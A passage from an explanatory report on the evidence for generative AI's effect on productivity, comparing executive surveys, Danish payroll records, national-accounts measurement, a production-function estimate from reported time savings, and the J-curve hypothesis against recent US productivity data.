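The answer bands could create part of the gap. Suppose AI raises a firm's output per worker by 1.2% and its revenue by 0.8%, with no change in headcount. The true gap is 0.4 points. But the productivity gain falls in the 1% to 5% band and counts as 3%, while the revenue gain falls under "little to no change" and counts as zero, so the measured gap is three points. At a firm with 118 employees, even leaving a post unfilled counts as zero, because one person is less than 1% of the staff.

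To test this, the researchers replaced the middle of each band with its lower end, then with its upper end, and the gap remained both times. Firms that answered "little to no change" may still have had small gains. But if every firm that gave this answer about revenue had really gained half a per cent, the average implied gain would have risen by less than half a point, well short of 1.2 points. The bands therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

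Executives may not know how much revenue AI brought in. A CFO can see that the monthly forecast arrives two days earlier, but can hardly tell whether a customer signed because of a better pitch, a lower price or a competitor's mistake. The researchers excluded "unsure" answers from the averages, yet they could still calculate an implied gain for 678 of the 734 firms in 2025. Executives who couldn't trace any revenue to AI may have chosen "little to no change" instead of "unsure", which would make the implied gain too low.

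Another possible explanation is that much of the extra output is internal, like the analyst's weekly slide deck, and will never bring in revenue. If revenue is only delayed, firms that reported large gains in 2025 should later grow faster than similar firms, which wouldn't happen if the extra output is internal. The CFO Survey runs every quarter, so researchers could test this by following the same firms.

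### Sales per employee in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a much larger survey, asked executives directly about sales per employee. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using an existing business panel in each country. Central banks run the American, British and German panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, so people are less likely to pose as executives than in a paid online survey.

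Of the executives, 89% said that adopting AI had no effect on "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. The share was 91% in the United States and Germany, 89% in Britain and 79% in Australia. More than 90% saw no effect on employment. The abstract of an Atlanta Fed version of *Firm Data on AI* (2026) says that more than 80% saw no effect on "either employment or productivity". The figures are compatible because some firms saw an effect on only one of the two, so fewer saw no effect on both.

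To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain below 5% as 2.5% and a larger gain as 7.5%, with the same values for losses. By this method, the average reported gain in sales per employee from AI was 0.29% over three years. American employees who answered the same question about their employers reported an average gain of 0.49%, compared with 0.24% among American executives.

This 0.29% over three years is half the implied gain that Baslandze and colleagues found for 2025 alone. The surveys differ less in the share of firms that gained than in the size of the gains. Between 10% and 25% of firms in the CFO Survey had a positive implied gain, not far above the 11% that saw any effect in the four-country survey. But when averaging, Baslandze and colleagues count a change above 10% as 15%, whereas Yotzov and colleagues count any change above 5% as 7.5%. A firm with a gain of 12%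 would therefore add twice as much to the first average as to the second.

The comparison also shows that the wording of the question matters. American finance executives who were asked about output per worker reported a gain of 1.8% in one year, while American executives who were asked about sales per employee reported 0.24% over three years. The wording can't explain the whole difference, because these were mostly different people, but the second question was about a figure that a company can see in its accounts.

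### Larger gains in the future

The executives in the four countries expected AI to have a much larger effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, which implies a rise in output of about 0.8%. Americans expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%, while Germans and Australians expected 0.9%. However, 60% of executives predicted no effect on productivity.

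Both research teams present evidence that executives forecast well. Baslandze and colleagues found that average forecasts for each sector were close to what later happened to revenue, prices, wages and costs. Yotzov and colleagues compared individual firms' sales with forecasts made a year earlier. In one of their panels, when a firm's growth forecast was ten percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was about five points higher. Executives clearly know something about their own firm's future, though their forecasts exaggerate the differences between firms. But forecasting total sales is much easier than forecasting how much of them AI will cause, and experience with ordinary business cycles may be of little help in estimating AI's effect.

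Executives and other staff have overestimated AI's effect on headcount. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected it to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction. The same pattern appeared among the 552 people who answered both times, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. Forecasts of revenue may be more accurate than forecasts of job cuts, but this error is a good reason not to treat the gains expected for 2026 as evidence of actual gains.

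Executives also talk mostly about the future when they address investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls from 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. On these calls, a listed company's managers discuss its results with investors and analysts. The study searched for words such as "productive" and "efficiency", then used a small language model to classify each sentence by whether it mentioned AI, whether productivity was rising, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

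By the end of 2025, about 15% of the sentences about productivity mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of those AI sentences referred to future gains, and about 95% described productivity as rising. Both shares were about 75% among the other sentences about productivity.

Managers have good reason to sound hopeful on these calls, because investors might sell the shares of a company that seemed to be falling behind. The study also counts sentences, so one chief executive who talks at length can outweigh several who have nothing to report. Neither problem easily explains why the economists found the same focus on the future in 2025 as in 2023. If gains were arriving after a delay of a year or two, managers should have begun to describe more of them in the past tense by 2025.

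### Revenue, costs and profit

Consulting firms tend to find more companies with a gain, mainly because they ask whether there was any change rather than how large it was. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in autumn 2025 for its *29th Global CEO Survey*. Thirty per cent said AI had increased revenue in the past 12 months, and 26% said it had lowered costs. These figures include the 12% who reported both, while 56% reported neither.

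The 56% includes companies where AI raised costs without adding revenue. Across the whole survey, 22% of chief executives said AI had increased their costs. A company where both revenue and costs rose counts among the 30%, even if it lost money on AI overall.

PwC found that companies with both benefits used AI in more areas of their business. For example, 44% of them had applied it widely to their own products, services and customer experiences, compared with 17% of other companies. The CFO Survey found a similar link between products and revenue. PwC attributes the results to "strong AI foundations", such as suitable technology and a clear plan, which it helps clients build. Successful companies may also have more money to spend on these foundations.

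McKinsey's question about operating profit is stricter in one respect, because profit is calculated after subtracting the cost of the tools. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, conducted in May and June 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with some operating profit. Only 6% of all respondents credited it with 5% or more and also described its value as significant. Both shares were about the same as in 2025, even though the share of organisations expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%.

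These results are some evidence against a short delay, because another year of use should have moved more companies into the 37%. They don't rule out progress, since a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 3% would count the same in both years. The delay may also be longer than a year, particularly at companies that have just started.

Many respondents saw savings in one part of the business, even if these did not show up in total profit. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there. The figure was 31% for strategy and corporate finance and 25% for knowledge management. A department's saving may not show up in the total if it is small, if AI raises costs elsewhere, or if the department spends the money on something else. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

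More than a quarter of the roughly 1,500 McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI at work were middle managers or staff without management duties, not executives. They can say whether AI makes them faster, but many probably know little about its effect on operating profit.

### How one company could give four different answers

Suppose a company with 118 employees and revenue of $46 million uses AI to write better pitches, which bring in another $200,000. Serving the new customers costs $160,000, and AI tools and training cost the other $40,000.

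The chief executive could truthfully tell PwC that AI had raised both revenue and costs. In the CFO Survey, the finance chief would choose "little to no change" because the extra revenue is only 0.4%, so the implied gain would be zero. An executive answering Yotzov and colleagues might report a small gain or none, depending on how they regard such a small change. The company would tell McKinsey that AI had no effect on operating profit.

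| Survey | Who answered, and how the answers count | Subject and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 American finance executives; each firm counts equally in the main averages | Revenue and employment over 12 months | Implied gain of 0.6%; zero or less at three-quarters of firms or more |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries; larger employers count for more, except in Australia | Sales per employee over three years | 89% saw no effect |
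| PwC | 4,454 chief executives; countries count in proportion to their GDP | Revenue and costs over 12 months | 56% saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | Operating profit, as of mid-2026 | 37% saw some effect |

Company size also affects the results. More than a quarter of the chief executives PwC surveyed run organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, while half the firms in the CFO Survey have revenue below $46 million. A very large company may run hundreds of AI projects and can report additional revenue if just one succeeds, even if the gain is tiny compared with total sales.

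Weighting survey responses can change a percentage even when the answers stay the same. If a survey covers one company with 910 employees and nine with ten each, and only the largest has gained from AI, then 10% of the companies have gained. Weighting each company by its number of employees gives 91%, which is also correct but measures the share of employees who work at a company that gained.

None of these surveys can fully separate companies where AI had no effect from companies where nobody measured one. An executive who ran a careful comparison and found nothing gives the same answer as one who never looked. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents with the largest gains were twice as likely as the others to have a set process for measuring AI's impact. Measuring may help companies find gains that others overlook, or improve the projects they measure. It may also lead them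 to report gains that are too large. A survey could help separate these cases by asking executives how they reached their answer and what they compared the results with.

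## Whether the gains reach pay, hours and national statistics

Payroll records are a useful check on surveys of workers and executives because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI has done. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to link workers' survey answers to monthly tax records of their earnings, hours and occupation. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they report that two years after the launch of ChatGPT, using a chatbot had made no detectable difference to pay or recorded hours.

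### What Danish payroll records show

The statistics office invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 completed each one. Respondents to the second survey came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Chatbots can save time in these occupations, so any effect on pay or employment should appear there first.

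Workers used chatbots much more where their employer supported it. The table compares employers that did nothing with those that encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained their staff.

| Share of workers | Employer did nothing | Employer took all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot for work | 41% | 93% |
| Used one every day | 7% | 28% |
| Users who saved more than an hour per day of use | 15% | 19% |
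| Users who had taken on new tasks because of AI | 8% | 18% |

The hour saved is counted per day of use, so someone who used a chatbot once a month could be in that group. Supportive employers had more than twice as many users, but only a slightly larger share of those users saved a lot of time. One reason may be that encouragement brings in people whose work benefits less.

When users saved time, 85% moved it to other tasks, about 30% spent longer on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure (they could give more than one answer). Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that people used the tools properly, and 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. AI also made work for people who saved no time with it, including 10% of teachers who had never used a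 chatbot for work. Their extra tasks mostly involved dealing with pupils who used AI.

#### Why higher pay among users proved nothing

Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, and who used chatbots, earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation. Other chatbot users earned 4% more. But tax records show that both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

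Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which measures how much the gap changed. If users earned 9% more than non-users in November 2022 and still earned 9% more in December 2024, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without chatbots, but users' pay had been rising slightly faster for some time. After allowing for that trend, the researchers ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2% in either direction. Their month-by-month estimates, which don't remove the trend, rule out effects above 3%.

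They found no effect on hours either, and none on the earnings of people who used chatbots daily, who saved more than an hour per day of use, or who had new AI-related tasks. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed as many people as before, for as many hours. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in several of the occupations, but by similar amounts whether or not workplaces encouraged AI. In line with the records, 97.7% of users said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

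Danish users saved about 3% of their time on average. If employers had passed the whole saving on as higher pay, the increase would have exceeded the 2% limit and been detectable. If they had passed on a third, pay would have risen by 1%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Most of these workers also negotiate their pay only once a year, so someone who started using a chatbot in late 2023 may have had a single negotiation before the data ended.

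Comparing users with non-users would also miss a change that affected both equally, such as AI holding down pay for everyone in marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard think such a change is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

The one visible change was in people's occupations. By December 2024, users' working time in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' had, because more users had recently moved into a new occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work. But people may also turn to chatbots because they are new to an occupation, and the earnings comparison is with all employed Danes, most of whom hadn't switched.

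#### What the study did not measure

The outcome data end in December 2024, before AI agents were common in offices. The researchers also had no company revenue figures after 2022, so they couldn't measure changes in output or profit. If a Danish firm's staff used the saved time to win customers, the firm could have become more profitable without changing anyone's pay or hours, and the findings would look the same as if it had gained nothing.

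Hours in payroll records don't show how hard someone works. An analyst who finishes early and reads the news until five has the same recorded hours as one who starts another report.

The study is strong evidence against a large early effect on wages, but it can't show why the time savings workers reported didn't raise their pay. Workers may have overestimated those savings, they may have accepted easier work in place of a pay rise, or their pay may catch up later.

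### How national accounts treat a slide deck

Gross domestic product, or GDP, counts goods and services sold to final buyers, such as households, along with investment and government services. Statisticians can also calculate it by adding up every producer's value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it buys from others and uses up. A slide deck for an internal meeting is a step in producing whatever the company sells. It adds nothing to the company's sales, so it has no separate value in the accounts.

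Suppose a company sells goods worth $1 million a year, buys $400,000 of materials and services, and employs people for 20,000 hours. Its value added is $600,000, or $30 an hour. An analyst there saves 100 hours a year with AI. The table shows what happens to measured productivity if we ignore the price of the tool.

| What happens to the 100 hours | Value added | Hours | Value added per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
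| The analyst makes more internal decks | $600,000 | 20,000 | $30.00 |
| The analyst rests at work | $600,000 | 20,000 | $30.00 |
| The company pays for 100 fewer hours | $600,000 | 19,900 | $30.15 |
| The analyst wins business that adds $10,000 | $610,000 | 20,000 | $30.50 |
| The analyst replaces a freelancer who charged $5,000 | $605,000 | 20,000 | $30.25 |

National productivity may not rise even when the company's does. When the company drops the freelancer, its value added rises by $5,000, but the freelancer's falls by the same amount. GDP per hour rises only if the freelancer works fewer hours or finds other customers. Winning business from a competitor likewise moves value added between companies without increasing the total.

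Statisticians count some internal work as investment, including research and development and software that a company writes for its own use. Nobody sells this work, so they value it mostly by what it cost, including the wages of the people who did it. If AI halves the hours needed to write a program, the program's recorded value may also fall by about half, leaving measured output per hour unchanged. Training staff and redesigning procedures usually don't count as investment.

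#### Better services at the same price

Statisticians estimate the volume of a service by dividing spending on it by a price index. If a consultant uses AI to write a better report for the same $10,000 fee, recorded output stays the same unless statisticians adjust the price index for quality. They can do this for computers using measures such as speed and memory size, but it is hard to measure how much better one piece of advice is than another.

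Even a plain time saving can be missing from productivity statistics. Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours on a contract at $300 an hour, and with AI spends six. The client's bill falls from $3,000 to $1,800. If the price index follows hourly rates, as some indexes for professional services do, it records no change in the price of legal work. Measured output then falls by 40%, the same as hours, so measured productivity doesn't rise. If the index followed the price of a whole contract, measured output would stay the same and output per hour would rise by two thirds.

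This matters less for GDP than for figures on individual industries. When a company buys the contract, statisticians understate both the law firm's output and the company's purchases, so they overstate the company's value added by the same amount. The two errors cancel in the national total, but not when the buyer is a household or a foreign customer.

Government work is a more basic problem because most of it has no price. Statisticians in many countries value much of it at what it costs to provide, so if civil servants write briefings faster on the same pay, recorded output doesn't change. Some countries count activities such as medical operations instead, but nobody has a sensible way to count policy advice. The headline American productivity figure covers only businesses outside farming, so it excludes government employees.

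*Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, examines whether AI's effects are missing from the statistics because the statistics are inadequate. It describes a working paper by Highfill and Samuels, who had to estimate AI's effect indirectly from industry data. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI had become widespread.

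### From hours saved to national productivity

The economists behind the American time-savings tracker used a model to estimate how much the saved hours could raise national productivity. They calculated that saving 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 would raise productivity by 1.1%. The St. Louis Fed post refers to "a standard model of aggregate production", and the textbook version of such a model is:

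Y = A × K^α × (E × H)^(1 − α)

- Y is the economy's output.
- K is its capital, such as buildings, machines and software.
- H is hours worked.
- E is the amount of work people get done in an hour, which starts at 1.
- α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.
- A stands for everything else that affects output.

If workers save a share s of their time and spend it working, E rises from 1 to 1/(1 − s). A saving of 1.4% therefore raises the work done per hour by 1.42%. With the same hours and the same capital, output per hour rises by about:

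(1 − α) × s

Output rises less than the amount of work done because people have no more buildings or equipment than before. If labour receives 65% of national income, output rises by roughly 0.65 × 1.42%, or 0.9%.

The economists' figure is a little higher because they also used data on wages. In this kind of model, an hour saved by a well-paid software developer adds more to output than an hour saved by a waiter. To reach 1.1% with a labour share of 65%, the wage-weighted time saving would have to be about 1.7%. That is plausible, since workers in computing and information services report some of the largest savings.

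The estimate that people are 33% more productive in each hour they use AI also comes from this calculation. The survey data only narrow AI use to between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours. Dividing the 1.1% gain by the midpoint, about 3.35%, gives 33%. Dividing it by the low end of the range gives 85%, and by the high end, 20%.

The most important assumption behind the 1.1% estimate is that workers turn all their saved time into output. The economists acknowledge that some may take it as leisure at work. If only half became output, the gain would be about 0.55%. The survey answers also count new tasks as if someone would otherwise have done them without AI, so 1.1% is better read as a rough upper limit on the gain from saved time than as a forecast.

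Applying the same ratio to the tracker's latest figure, 2.2% of hours, gives a ceiling of about 1.7% on the total productivity gain since generative AI arrived. Annual productivity growth reflects only the increase during the year. The time saved rose from about 1.8% of hours in the spring of 2025 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, which would have added at most 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth.

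The tracker misses other ways AI can raise output, such as helping companies invent products. Its top answer band also hides increases among the heaviest users. Even so, faster memos and slide decks can explain only a small part of the growth in a year when productivity rose by 2% or more.

### Do industries that save more time grow faster?

In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) compared the time savings reported by workers in each industry with the change in the industry's productivity growth since before the pandemic, as measured in official data. Productivity growth tended to improve more in industries with larger time savings. The economists see this as a hint that generative AI may already be affecting productivity, but stress that the correlation can't be interpreted as causal.

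Output per hour across American business grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, and by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2025. The faster growth added 1.89 percentage points in total. By the economists' method, the time savings reported in spring 2025 could account for about 1.4 of those points if workers had turned every saved minute into output.

The two numbers are close, but this does not establish that AI raised productivity. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut staff. If sales hold up, such cuts raise output per employee whether or not the remaining staff use AI. Growing companies can also afford more software, so higher productivity may lead to AI use as well as result from it. And a comparison of a few broad industries can depend heavily on one or two of them.

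The information sector is the obvious candidate, because it includes software, publishing and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the whole economy's. Workers in the sector also report some of the largest time savings. But some of its companies sell AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. A sector can therefore become more productive because customers are buying AI, even if its own analysts don't write reports any faster.

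Comparing companies within one industry would be more convincing, particularly if some got AI earlier for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. If AI is the cause, their productivity growth should speed up after they adopt the tools, not before.

### The productivity J-curve

The argument that AI's gains are still to come rests largely on the J-curve, a model by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. The time staff spend on training and reorganisation is an investment, because its benefits come later, but statisticians mostly count the hours worked without recording what they produce as investment.

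Suppose a company's staff work 1,000 hours a year and make one unit of output an hour. In the second year, they spend 100 of those hours learning to use AI and changing how they work. In the third year, they can make 5% more.

| Year | Hours making products | Hours of unrecorded investment | Units made | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
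| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| While investing | 900 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 1,000 | 0 | 1,050 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The last column values each hour of investment at one unit. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, the low point of the J-curve, although the staff are working as productively as before.

The statistics later overstate total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra hours and recorded capital can't explain. The additional 50 units in the third year are a return on the 100 hours invested in the second. Because the statistics don't record that investment, the whole increase looks like an improvement that required no investment. In a real economy, companies invest and earn returns at the same time. Measured productivity is too low while new investment exceeds the returns on earlier investment, and too high once the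 returns are larger.

Electricity is the usual precedent. Many factories first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout, with little benefit. The bigger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, drew on this history in a February 2026 speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). He said that AI, too, would probably require retraining, new management practices and costly experiments, and noted that some firms had already abandoned their trials.

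#### How much the J-curve could hide

Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results fit such a dip, because employers were investing in training and new procedures while pay and hours didn't change. But they didn't measure output, so they can't show that it fell or that it will rise. They would have found the same results if the new tasks were mostly extra paperwork.

The time spent learning to use the tools also looks too small to hide a large gain. In its model of Copilot, Forrester assumed that each new user would spend 16 hours on formal and informal training in the first year, or 0.9% of a 1,760-hour working year. If two workers in five became users in the same year, this training would reduce output per hour across the economy by less than 0.4%. For the J-curve to hide a productivity gain of several per cent, companies would need to spend far more time redesigning their work than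 learning the software. Some surely do, but many have only given their staff licences.

The J-curve might not hold for AI, and researchers could test whether it does. Companies could record the hours they spend on training and reorganisation. If these were few, there would be little hidden investment to produce later gains. Economists could also add an estimate of the investment to measured output. If productivity growth still looked weak, unrecorded investment would not explain the missing gain.

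The most direct test is to follow companies over time. If the theory is right, those that invested heavily in reorganising around AI in 2023 and 2024 should later produce more per hour than similar companies that didn't. Researchers in Denmark could run this test once they have newer revenue data to link to the survey. If the heavy investors were no more productive than the others by, say, 2029, there would be good reason to doubt the theory.

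### The latest productivity figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is a rise of about 0.9% over the three months. In manufacturing, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3%.

Changes over a full year are less erratic. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March, gave a first estimate of 2.8% for the year to the end of 2025. Annual growth therefore seems to have slowed during 2026, while workers' reported time savings were still rising slowly.

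US productivity growth is nevertheless faster than it was in the 2010s. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts average growth at 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. The paper expresses doubt that the pattern across sectors points to a technology boom.

Part of the increase may come from changes in who is working. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, points to tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary employment, both of which removed workers from jobs with relatively low output per hour. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten others each produce $30, for an average of $93. If one of the ten leaves, the average rises by 0.7% to $93.64, although none of the remaining workers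 produces more.

Total factor productivity has grown more slowly than output per hour. The St. Louis Fed cites an estimate that it grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, adjusted for how intensively companies used their workers and equipment. Output per hour can rise without any growth in total factor productivity if each worker has more capital. Data centres are capital, so the AI boom could raise national output per hour through investment in construction and computer chips before it makes any office more efficient.

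#### Economists' estimates of AI's share

Most economists who examined the American data in 2026 attributed little of the recent pickup in productivity to AI. In a November paper, Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small. They think the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment* similarly reports that most studies of the whole economy find limited evidence of a significant effect, perhaps because it is too soon.

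Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, is among the few to give a number, estimating that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total to American productivity since 2019. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a July article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quoted his estimate. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, so AI would account for only a small part of that growth. The estimate is also less than a third of the 1.7% ceiling implied by the tracker, perhaps because workers turned only some of their saved time into output.

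Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they hired people to explore AI before knowing how to use it. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that is right, the national average combines large gains at a few companies with losses at others, and it could rise quickly as more companies learn to use AI well.

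Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. He calculated that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and that total factor productivity had since fallen.

These economists disagree less about the future. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Syverson says AI is plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects on productivity. Furman's preferred forecast is that annual growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

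An extra percentage point of productivity growth every year would be easy to detect after five or six years, since output per hour would be over 5% higher than on the previous trend. The 0.3 points that AI time savings could have added over the past year are much harder to detect, because annual growth changed by more than twice that much between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.
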